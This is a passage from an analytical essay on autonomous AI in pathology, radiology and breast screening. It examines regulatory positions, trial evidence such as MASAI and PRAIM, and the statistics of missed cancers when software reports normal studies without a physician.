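Ibex Prostate Detect, which the FDA cleared in 2025, also alerts pathologists to cancers they may have missed (CAP Today, *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect*, 2025). *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026), a review by the consultancy Innolitics, found that the manufacturers of four cleared slide tools intended all of them to support the pathologist. MLO's *PathAI receives FDA clearance for AISight Dx platform for primary diagnosis* describes AISight Dx as a system for managing slide images, on which the pathologist makes the diagnosis, so its clearance "for use in primary diagnosis" is less radical than it sounds.

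Other tools estimate what will happen to a patient after diagnosis. ArteraAI Prostate analyses a biopsy slide and gives the ten-year risk that the cancer will spread or kill the patient, according to CAP Today's *ArteraAI Prostate gets breakthrough device designation* (2025). The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists a breast cancer version as cleared on 4 May 2026.

### Is a prediction different from a diagnosis?

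The evidence for Paige Prostate supports CAP's distinction for current products. The software assessed single slides, whereas a pathologist diagnoses a patient and can order more tests when the slide is unclear. Good performance on single slides does not establish that software could diagnose a patient.

But a pathologist's opinion that some cells are malignant is also an inference, and later evidence can prove it wrong. It differs from the software's output in how much evidence goes into it and in who is responsible for it. Manufacturers can narrow the difference in evidence. ArteraAI Breast already combines slides with clinical information, according to Innolitics' *ArteraAI Breast*. Responsibility depends on law, which legislators can change. CAP's slogan describes the current arrangement well, but it does not show that a machine could never diagnose safely.

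The ArteraAI tools are predictive in CAP's sense, but it is hard to give their output the review that CAP insists on. A pathologist can re-examine an area that Paige Prostate has marked and disagree, whereas nobody can tell from a slide whether a ten-year risk should be 8% or 12%. The pathologist can confirm that the right slide was used and judge whether the figure fits the rest of the case, but largely has to trust it.

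Autoverification is a harder test because software releases results that doctors act on, and no physician in the laboratory reviews them. CAP would probably reply that a potassium of 4.4 is a measurement, and that the doctor who ordered the test interprets it. Medicare makes a similar distinction. Under the payment rule that FindLaw reproduces, a pathologist's clinical consultation must concern an abnormal result, require medical judgment and produce a written narrative report, so a normal potassium does not qualify. National Law Review reports that Medicare also created a separate payment code for a physician's interpretation of molecular tests, while keeping the tests on the laboratory fee schedule. CAP could add that its statements were about AI, whereas autoverification usually follows fixed rules that the director can read.

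I find no breach of CAP's line in the potassium example, but the line is thinner for other tests.

HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months, and doctors commonly diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above, usually after a second test. In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, four versions of the autoverification software released between 79% and 84% of results. In one version the reporting limits held back fewer than 1% of results, so those released probably included many in the diabetic range. A doctor still makes the diagnosis, but bases it mostly on the HbA1c result.

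The software also decides in every case whether the result is credible enough to send. Under CAP's checklist, an authorised person must otherwise make that decision. Pathologists have accepted this autonomy under conditions that suit blood tests well: a director can write the rules out in full, control samples reveal many faults within hours, and a doctor who doubts a result can usually take more blood.

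A laboratory could try something similar with tissue by letting software report every prostate biopsy below a set suspicion score as benign. One obstacle is the federal signature rule. Another is that the laboratory would need evidence of how many cancers were among the biopsies nobody read, and the Paige Prostate study measured only how many more cancers pathologists found when they read every slide with the software's help.

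## Chest X-rays: whether normal films need a radiologist

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong. Software might identify and report the clearly normal films itself, leaving the rest to a radiologist. The FDA allowed this arrangement, known as rule-out, for cervical smears in 1998. Hospitals in Europe have been able to buy such software for chest films since 2022. In the United States, two radiology societies asked the FDA in 2020 not to authorise such software yet, and the agency appears not to have authorised any as of early December 2026.

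### The 2020 letter to the FDA

At an FDA workshop in February 2020, researchers and developers suggested ways to authorise software that interprets images without a radiologist. The American College of Radiology (ACR), which publishes practice standards for American radiologists, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected in a joint letter that it was "premature" for the FDA even to consider such software (HealthITAnalytics, *ACR, RSNA Caution FDA Against Autonomous AI in Medical Imaging*). This included software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical diseases (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

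The societies doubted that software tested in one hospital would work in another. Patients, X-ray machines and machine settings vary, and published research suggested that algorithms often did poorly when these changed. Equipment also changes over time, and nobody had a settled way to check that an algorithm stayed accurate. The societies added that radiologists use what they know about the patient and notice problems that nobody asked about. A film taken to look for pneumonia may also show a broken rib, and software that replaced the radiologist would have to report that too.

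The letter also cited a survey of ACR members, in which only 30% of radiologists used AI in their clinical practice. Among users, 93% called the results inconsistent, and 95% said they would not use the algorithms unless a physician also read the images. The respondents had their own work at stake and were judging the assistive products of the time, so their answers do not show how many patients autonomous software would harm.

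The societies asked the FDA to wait until supervised AI was more widely used and had a documented safety record. They also wanted testing at several sites, labels naming the equipment each product supports, and continuous monitoring after sale. *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020) quotes their doubt that the FDA could ensure the safety of algorithms that keep learning after installation unless a physician oversaw each use.

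It was reasonable to ask to wait for a supervised record, but for rule-out that record must show how often films the software would have closed turned out to be abnormal. A radiologist who has already seen the software's verdict may be too influenced by it to count these fairly.

In their letter, the societies did welcome autonomous AI that would measure chronic conditions found incidentally on scans and send the results straight to the patient's care team. A scan taken after an accident, for example, may also show emphysema, a fatty liver or thinning bones. Radiologists often mention these conditions in their reports, but the findings are overlooked and never reach the patient's list of medical problems.

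This would have left radiologists all of their reading work, so Gieryn's account of boundary work would predict that they would concede it. But it was also safer than rule-out software, because nobody would look at the film if that software missed a tumour. If the software missed thinning bones, the radiologist would still read the scan and the patient would be no worse off than before, though a false alarm could lead to needless tests.

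### Why retinal screening came first

The societies compared these uses to the autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. The FDA had authorised a system for this in 2018, now called LumineticsCore. According to Nancy Pham, a Stanford radiologist cited in Keen's *Automation, not replacement*, it looks for moderate to severe retinopathy, and the patient then gets either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the examination in 12 months.

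Two differences probably explain why the FDA allowed LumineticsCore but not an equivalent for chest films. LumineticsCore detects a single disease, so a trial can test nearly everything it is meant to do, whereas a chest film can show dozens of unrelated conditions. Retinopathy also usually develops slowly, so the next annual examination has a fair chance of catching a miss, but a patient sent home with an unreported collapsed lung may die before anyone takes another film.

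The FDA's decision on retinal screening was a weak precedent for radiology, partly because the alternative to using the software is different. Clinics can use LumineticsCore without an eye specialist, and many of their patients might otherwise have no eye examination. Hospitals that take chest X-rays normally already have a radiologist to read them, so X-ray software has to be compared with that radiologist.

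### ChestLink in Europe

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports normal chest films on its own. Sectra's *Oxipit* lists ChestLink as Class IIb, the second-highest of the European Union's main risk classes for medical devices. Sectra, which makes imaging software, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

ChestLink issues a finished report without a radiologist only when it finds no abnormality and its confidence is high. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* also describes a page where staff can follow its work through live updates and daily summaries.

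Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, the software processes the hospital's own past films and reports, perhaps two years of them, to estimate how many films it could close with high certainty. Its maker, Oxipit, expects it to automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting. Before certification, Oxipit ran the software under supervision at pilot sites for more than a year, on over 500,000 films. The American societies wanted the FDA to wait for roughly this kind of record.

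Pham put ChestLink's precision in identifying normal films at 99.9%. If that figure is right, one in every 1,000 films it clears is abnormal. A department that takes 100,000 chest films a year and lets ChestLink clear 15% to 40% of them would send out 15 to 40 mistaken "normal" reports a year. Some of the missed findings would be trivial, but others might be important.

That figure cannot simply be carried from one hospital to another, because it depends on how many patients are ill. The share of cleared films that are abnormal is

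pm / (pm + (1 − p)c),

where p is the proportion of all films that are abnormal, m is the proportion of abnormal films that the software wrongly clears, and c is the proportion of normal films that it clears. Suppose that the software clears 30% of normal films and 0.27% of abnormal ones. At a clinic where 10% of films are abnormal, one cleared film in 1,000 is wrong. On a hospital ward where half are abnormal, the same software is wrong on nine in 1,000, and it also saves less work, since it clears 15% of all films instead of 27%.

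Oxipit's preliminary analysis has the advantage of using the hospital's own patients. But it relies on old reports, and radiologists miss things too. If the software clears a film on which the original radiologist overlooked a small tumour, the comparison counts this as agreement. The trial that supported AutoPap's approval had a similar weakness.

Certification also does not oblige a hospital to use ChestLink without a radiologist. In March 2026 the German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose Oxipit after comparing three vendors on more than 700 cases. According to Oxipit (2026), the institute wanted software to detect abnormalities, put urgent films first and fill in draft reports, all of which keep a radiologist involved. One customer proves little about European practice, but this case shows that a hospital may buy from a company with permission for autonomous reporting and still prefer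 assistance. Certification has since extended to breast screening. In September 2026 the company Vara won it for autonomous reports on normal mammograms (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*).

### What radiologists disagree about

Radiologists disagree about whether chest films need a radiologist to read them. At RSNA's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reporting them requires neither a medical degree nor radiology training. Warren Gefter, an emeritus radiologist at the same university, replied that current AI was not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret them alone. In an informal poll described in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll is a poor guide to the whole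 profession, but nearly a third is a large minority in favor of giving away work.

Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, thought AI was not ready, mainly because of errors by generative models that write whole reports. Hong estimated that 15–20% of these reports contain a hallucination or an unsupported statement, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. When Hong compared four models, hallucination rates ranged from 5% to 55%. In another study, chest radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI-written reports without changes.

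This is good evidence against letting those models report every film. It is less relevant to ChestLink, which only has to identify clearly normal films and can leave any it is unsure about to a radiologist. A model could describe pneumonia poorly and still be good at recognising healthy lungs. People on both sides often confuse the question of whether software can replace radiologists on all chest films with the question of whether it can clear a quarter of them.

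### Positions taken by colleges outside the United States

The ACR and RSNA had earlier asked the FDA to wait, but by 2024 they had moved towards describing how to judge autonomous software. They joined the Canadian, European, and Australian and New Zealand radiology societies in a statement on developing, buying and monitoring AI. According to RSNA, the statement suggests ways to check that tools remain stable and safe in use, and to assess whether they might be suitable to work autonomously.

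One of the signatories, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR), took a firmer position that year. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) called for a "human in the loop approach". A month later, the college said in *AI used for treatment must have doctor oversight, says College* (2024) that specialist doctors must oversee AI used to treat patients. Its president, John Slavotinek, quoted in AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*, asked members to supervise AI closely and spoke of robust monitoring. Supervision could mean approving every report or only watching results as they go out.

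In Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. That person need not be a radiologist, and trained radiographers already report many films in the National Health Service. A hospital that wanted software to report alone would therefore have to satisfy these regulations as well as buy a certified product. Assistive AI is already common in Britain, where 69% of radiology departments were using AI tools in the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census, according to the college's *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*.

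### The ACR's 2026 guidance

At its 2026 annual meeting, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved the college's first guidance on using imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defines a "qualified end-user" as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI, has training in the specific model and can judge whether its output is valid.

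This definition is sound on safety grounds, because someone who cannot read a chest film is unlikely to notice when the software misreads it. It also keeps the work with radiologists and other doctors trained in imaging. A family doctor who wanted to rely on a "normal" report straight from the software would usually not qualify. However, the definition only requires users to be able to read the film without help, and they don't have to do so before seeing the software's answer.

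The college recommends against communicating or permanently storing AI output unless a physician has made it part of the usual reporting process. A hospital that let software send out normal reports unread would be going against that advice. The college also tells practices to consider whether AI output should go directly into the patient's record or only after a qualified user has reviewed it, which on its own would seem to leave the decision open.

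The advice is not binding. The ACR calls its practice parameters educational tools and says they are neither inflexible rules nor a legal standard of care. It says a doctor who departs substantially from one "may consider" recording the reasons. The college cites a 2013 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat one of its standards as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray imaging. It also cites an Arizona judge's separate opinion that published guidelines can help a court decide what a doctor owed a patient. A hospital could therefore ignore the parameter without breaking any rule, but still have to justify that decision if a tumour were missed.

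Accreditation may give the guidance more force, because a facility can fail an assessment. On 1 December 2026 the ACR announced a programme to accredit radiology facilities that use AI, and ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. Assessors will examine how each facility governs its AI, tests it locally, trains staff and monitors performance, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The consequences of failing will depend on whether insurers, states or hospital owners come to require accreditation.

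The American College of Radiology's method of monitoring suits assistive AI much better than autonomous AI. The college explains that its registry, Assess-AI, compares a product's output with findings that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. If no radiologist reads a film, there is no report to compare. A department that let AI clear films without a radiologist would have to send radiologists a large sample of those films, because an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce only about two errors in a sample of 2,000.

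### The petition to relax FDA review

Most companies that want to sell radiology AI in the United States must first file a 510(k), a notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2021 the American College of Radiology (ACR), RSNA and SIIM opposed a proposal by the outgoing health secretary to permanently exempt several types of radiology software from this requirement. The ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) called it a "midnight" proposal.

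The Australian company Harrison.ai asked for a narrower exemption in October 2025, covering software that detects, diagnoses or prioritises suspected disease. Under its proposal, a company with one clearance for a related product could release new ones without a 510(k) if it monitored them after sale and limited distribution to sites that trained their staff. Radiologists would still have read the images. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the company argued American review was so burdensome that manufacturers offered fewer functions in the United States than in Europe.

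This time the American College of Radiology (2026) did not oppose the idea outright, but set out ten recommendations in case the FDA agreed. It wanted the exemption limited to companies with experience of the same type of device, imaging method and part of the body, so that a clearance for flat chest X-rays would not cover three-dimensional scans. It also wanted public information on each product, more inspections, and a way to reverse the exemption quickly. Manufacturers would have to take part in an independent national registry. The college offered its own Assess-AI as an example, so it stood to gain influence from this requirement.

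ACR members also objected because they expected the exemption to shift the work of checking software from the FDA and manufacturers to hospitals and radiologists, who receive no dedicated payment for it. Large institutions might manage the checks, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Members were also unsure how an exemption would affect their liability.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it. The agency said that one clearance does not show that a company is good at developing or testing the next product. Over several years, it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the applications came from companies that already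 had a clearance.

Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA rejected this because a radiologist often does not know at the time whether the patient has the disease. On a mammogram, for example, a suspicious mark may need a biopsy before anyone can tell whether the software was right. The petition concerned software used alongside a radiologist, but the FDA's objection applies even more strongly to rule-out, where no radiologist sees the images the software clears.

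### Would hospitals replace radiologists if they could?

A week before that decision, Mitchell Katz told a meeting of New York hospital leaders that regulation was the remaining obstacle. Katz is a doctor and runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. He said hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory work, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. He proposed rule-out, with AI reading images first and radiologists checking those it found abnormal, and expected major savings from using it in breast screening.

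Two other hospital chiefs supported the idea. David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center network said that when its AI gave a negative result for a woman not at high risk, it was wrong only about three times in 10,000. This rate is low partly because most women screened do not have cancer. If 50 in every 10,000 did, a system that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. Three errors would be far fewer, but would still mean missing about 6% of the cancers. To judge the proposal, one would also need to know how many of those cancers a radiologist would have found.

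Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and accused hospitals of being happy to cut costs at patients' expense. Suhail offered no error rates either. The doctors' union at Katz's hospitals was more restrained. In *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*, Quee (2026) welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' judgment without replacing it and said the union would ask Katz to clarify his remarks.

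Katz was partly right about regulation. American hospitals cannot buy an equivalent of ChestLink that the FDA has authorised for autonomous use. But Katz urged colleagues to seek changes to New York's rules, and the state cannot grant FDA authorisation. Even without the legal barriers, a hospital would still have to show that the software works on its own patients, which is much of what the FDA asks manufacturers to prove.

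American companies and hospitals are concentrating on software that drafts the whole report for a radiologist to approve. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reported in June that the FDA had authorised none of these tools, although some radiology practices were already using them in approved research studies. The FDA has since given Harrison.ai's drafting software a breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices that does not permit their sale (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, has the same status, and AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* says the radiologist keeps final approval. A radiologist using these tools would still sign the report on every normal film, but might start from a draft that already describes it as normal.

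## Breast screening: from second reader to sole reader

In most organised screening programmes in Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Software can replace one of them and a radiologist will still read every case, which is not possible for a chest X-ray that only one radiologist would have read. Swedish researchers began testing such arrangements in 2021. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

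### Two readers in Europe, one in the United States

Screening is for women without symptoms, and around 97% of mammograms are normal, according to Vara. Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on healthy women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how double reading works in Germany. Two radiologists independently read four images, two of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in the study, 118 had their case discussed, 42 came back for tests and 6 turned out to have cancer.

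Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) report in *ESR Essentials* that double reading is unblinded in the Swedish region of Skåne, so one radiologist's opinion can influence the other's.

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads a screening mammogram. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret it, and federal rules require the written report to name this "interpreting physician". If software replaced that radiologist, no physician would read the mammogram, whereas a European programme that replaces one of its readers with software still has a radiologist reading it. Mitchell Katz's proposal for New York would therefore conflict with this law even if the FDA authorised the software.

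Companies such as Hologic and iCAD have sold computer-aided detection software for mammograms since the early 2000s. It marks places on the image for the radiologist to inspect but does not judge how suspicious they are, and it has often marked too many harmless ones. Newer systems also estimate how suspicious a finding or a whole examination is, and a screening programme can use that estimate to decide how many radiologists should read the mammogram.

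### MASAI: software chooses between one reader and two

In Sweden, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. The software, Transpara, marked suspicious places on the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Its risk score therefore determined whether a second radiologist read an examination, but radiologists made every decision to recall a woman.

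Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. The number of readings could have fallen by at most half, because every film was still read at least once. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* repeats these figures from an earlier analysis of the trial.

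Finding more cancers does not establish that screening misses fewer dangerous ones, so researchers also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the result is compatible with 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, 82 against 93, but chance could easily explain the difference.

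Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same rate of false alarms. This difference needs careful interpretation because the AI group also had more cancers in total, about 8.0 per 1,000 women compared with 6.8, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number, so most of the surplus is probably tumours that ordinary reading would have found in a later round or that would never have harmed the woman. Finding a tumour earlier helps in the first case, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, meaning able to spread, so it is less likely that most of them were harmless.

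MASAI is good evidence for dropping the second radiologist from lower-risk films, but it could not test what happens when nobody reads them. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and some of the software now has a larger role than it had in MASAI. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, software replaced one of the two radiologists on every film. According to Eisemann and colleagues' summary, one radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. The company Lunit announced in September 2026 that its software would act as an autonomous second reader in Stockholm (Hall, 2026, *The Reading Room Podcast*).

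### PRAIM: software tags the film and two radiologists still read it

The German study PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but let the software decide less. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with Vara's software case by case.

In this viewer, the software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list of work. It also had what Vara calls a safety net, an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed where to look again, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. The software could not close a case or remove a reader from it.

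An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its radiologists used the viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalled women slightly less often. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught a few.

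The adjustment matters because the radiologists' choice of viewer distorted the comparison. Some read the films tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This pushed cancers into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Without the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain depends on it. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but a randomised trial would not have had this problem. MedTech Dive notes that Vara paid for the study, and Vara's chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, is an author.

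The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal. Radiologists found 45 cancers among these 262,055 examinations, or 1.7 per 10,000. The true figure must be higher, because cancers missed by the software and both radiologists would be found only later, and the paper did not include interval cancers, which were left to a follow-up after two to three years. Radiologists using the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged films, compared with 30 on films without a tag or an alert. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged films, compared with 2.3 in the control group. With so few cases and no random assignment, this difference may mean little, but it is what one would expect if the tag made radiologists less attentive.

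Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged films. Screening in the AI group would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers it detected, but its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls. They called the scenario "fictitious", and it assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining films exactly as they did.

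### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026 Vara announced that it had certification for this scenario under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, in the same risk class as the chest X-ray software ChestLink. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026) reproduces the press release. Vara's software may report examinations without a radiologist reading them if it classifies them as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read all other examinations. The certificate covers only organised population screening. It excludes diagnostic work and women who have symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

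This is rule-out, but the words "at least one" also matter. In PRAIM, two radiologists read the suspicious films as well. Since October 2025, Vara has had certification for software that acts as an independent second reader, so a programme that used both permissions could have no radiologist reading the normal films and only one reading the rest.

Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets each site's operating point, the threshold below which the software may clear a film. ATMON also tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the state of the software, daily performance, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, compares it to an autopilot that returns control to the pilots.

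The press release calls ATMON the "continuous human oversight" that EU law will require for high-risk AI. As described, though, ATMON is mostly software supervising software, with people taking over after an alarm. Neither the release nor Muff's post mentions radiologists checking a sample of the cleared films, which is the most direct way to find out what the software has missed. The Next Web reports that the legal requirement will apply to medical devices only from August 2028.

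The Next Web's main criticism, a fair one, is that Vara cites PRAIM as the evidence behind the certificate, although PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading. The study does contain relevant evidence, because radiologists read the tagged films and the cancers they found could be counted. But a human read every woman's films in the study, and radiologists may behave differently when they see only films the software could not clear. A regulator may have seen data that Vara has not published. Vara has not said which certification body assessed it.

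A trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to the certified arrangement, though not with Vara's product. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that software excluded low-risk mammograms from human reading and radiologists read about a third of the total. According to the trial's abstract, which the French cancer institute INCa reproduces, workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the trial's limit. As with AutoPap, the result applies to the whole workflow and does not show how many cancers the unread mammograms contained.

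### How many missed cancers would be acceptable?

Suppose that a programme screens 100,000 women and that 600 of them have breast cancer, counting both the cancers that screening finds and those that appear before the next round. The software clears 60% of the examinations, and 3 in every 10,000 cleared films belong to a woman with cancer. It would then miss

100,000 × 0.60 × 3/10,000 = 18 cancers.

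The other 582 are among the 40,000 films that radiologists still read.

Eighteen cancers are 3% of the total, a figure that has to be judged against how many radiologists would have missed. At the sensitivity of ordinary double reading in MASAI, two radiologists would find about 443 of the 600 cancers and miss 157. The German programme did no better, detecting about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

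Comparing 18 with 157, however, overstates the software's safety, because under either arrangement radiologists would miss many of the 582 cancers in the films they read. The software should be judged by how many of the 18 cancers radiologists would have found. In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 tagged films, which suggests roughly 10 in 60,000. Clearing the films unread would therefore delay diagnosis for about 10 women. The programme would find as many cancers as before if radiologists, with more time or better software, found 10 more of the other 582. Those cancers would be in different women, though, and the 10 whose diagnosis was delayed would have had a better chance under the old system.

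Not every interval cancer is somebody's mistake. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later developed interval cancers. Only 37 of the mammograms showed signs of cancer. The other 82 showed none even in hindsight, because a tumour may grow quickly or be invisible on an X-ray. Some of the 18 cancers would be of this kind, and no reader could have found them.

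Numbers this small are also hard for a monitoring system to detect. The median site in PRAIM screened about 40,000 women in 20 months, and screening would be expected to find roughly 250 cancers among them, give or take 30 by chance. If the software's miss rate there doubled from 3 to 6 per 10,000 cleared films, the site would miss at most 7 more cancers. ATMON could not distinguish that from an ordinary fluctuation in the detection rate. It might detect the cause, such as a new X-ray machine, but only follow-up would reveal the missed cancers.

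A simple calculation gives the amount of follow-up needed. Let p be the true rate of missed cancers among cleared films. If the films are independent, the chance of finding no missed cancer in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hospital that follows up 1,000 cleared films and finds no cancer has shown only that the miss rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, ten times the rate in the example. To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a programme needs about 30,000 cleared films with no missed cancers, or about 47,000 with one.

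At the setting PRAIM used, Vara's software would fail that standard, since radiologists found more than 1 cancer per 10,000 films it cleared. A programme that wanted fewer misses could lower the threshold and accept a smaller saving in reading work, but it would then have to show that the new setting met the standard. At PRAIM's clearance rate, a site of median size would need more than two years to collect 30,000 cleared films, and about two more years to follow up the last of them.

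By then it would probably be running different software. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and updates can change the results a good deal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of Transpara gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. A programme can get an answer sooner by pooling results from many sites, but it has to assume that the software performs the same way at all of them. The American radiology societies doubted this in their letter to the FDA about chest films.

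### Who can let a programme use it

The certificate lets Vara sell autonomous reporting in Europe, but screening programmes follow national rules, and Muff expects none to adopt it "tomorrow". Vara says its software already runs in more than half of Germany's organised screening programme. According to DocCheck, two independent doctors must still read every mammogram there. DocCheck also quotes the German clinical guideline, which calls for researchers to test AI soon as a replacement for double reading.

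German radiologists cannot change the rule alone. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what statutory health insurance covers, issues the screening directive. A radiation-protection ordinance from the environment ministry and a contract annex for doctors add conditions. In August 2025 the committee's three impartial members objected to a shortened procedure for reviewing changes to approved screening, including changes to how doctors read the images. They argued that such changes directly affect benefit and harm (G-BA's *Stellungnahme der unparteiischen Mitglieder des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2025)). Their objection was prompted by a more modest question, whether medical assistants could take mammograms while a doctor supervised remotely.

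That November, in a second statement, G-BA's *Stellungnahme der unparteiischen Mitglieder des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2025), they wrote that adding automated AI to double reading would have far-reaching significance for doctors' work. They expected this use of AI to get a full scientific evaluation if it passed a preliminary check. Both radiologists and manufacturers would have a say in any change to the directive. When the committee opened a consultation in July 2026 on screening younger women, it invited written comments from the German Medical Association, the specialist societies and the manufacturers (G-BA's *Beschluss zur Einleitung des Stellungnahmeverfahrens* (2026)).

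Another obstacle is that AI mammography had no clear route to payment in routine German care in 2026, according to Mathias Goyen of GE HealthCare (which sells imaging equipment), cited in AuntMinnieEurope's *Röko 2026* (2026).

No European or German radiology body appears to have responded publicly to Vara's certificate by early December 2026. The European Society of Breast Imaging set out its position a year earlier, in recommendations by Schiaffino and colleagues. It regards all current AI tools for breast imaging as optional aids, whose findings a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report. It also accepts that AI could "at least partly replace one of the readers" in double reading, provided that programmes monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers found. The society accepted this before long-term results were available, but its recommendations do not extend to replacing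 both readers.

American breast radiologists have been more open about what they might lose. Amy Patel, who chairs the American College of Radiology's advocacy network, told Hall that autonomous screening was not "inherently a bad idea" but questioned whether the evidence and regulation were strong enough to remove a human reader. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh worried about pay. Many American breast radiologists are paid by the volume of their work, and screening supplies much of it. Berg said that if software handled the normal mammograms, radiologists could spend whole days on only complex or diagnostic cases, and their pay could change dramatically.

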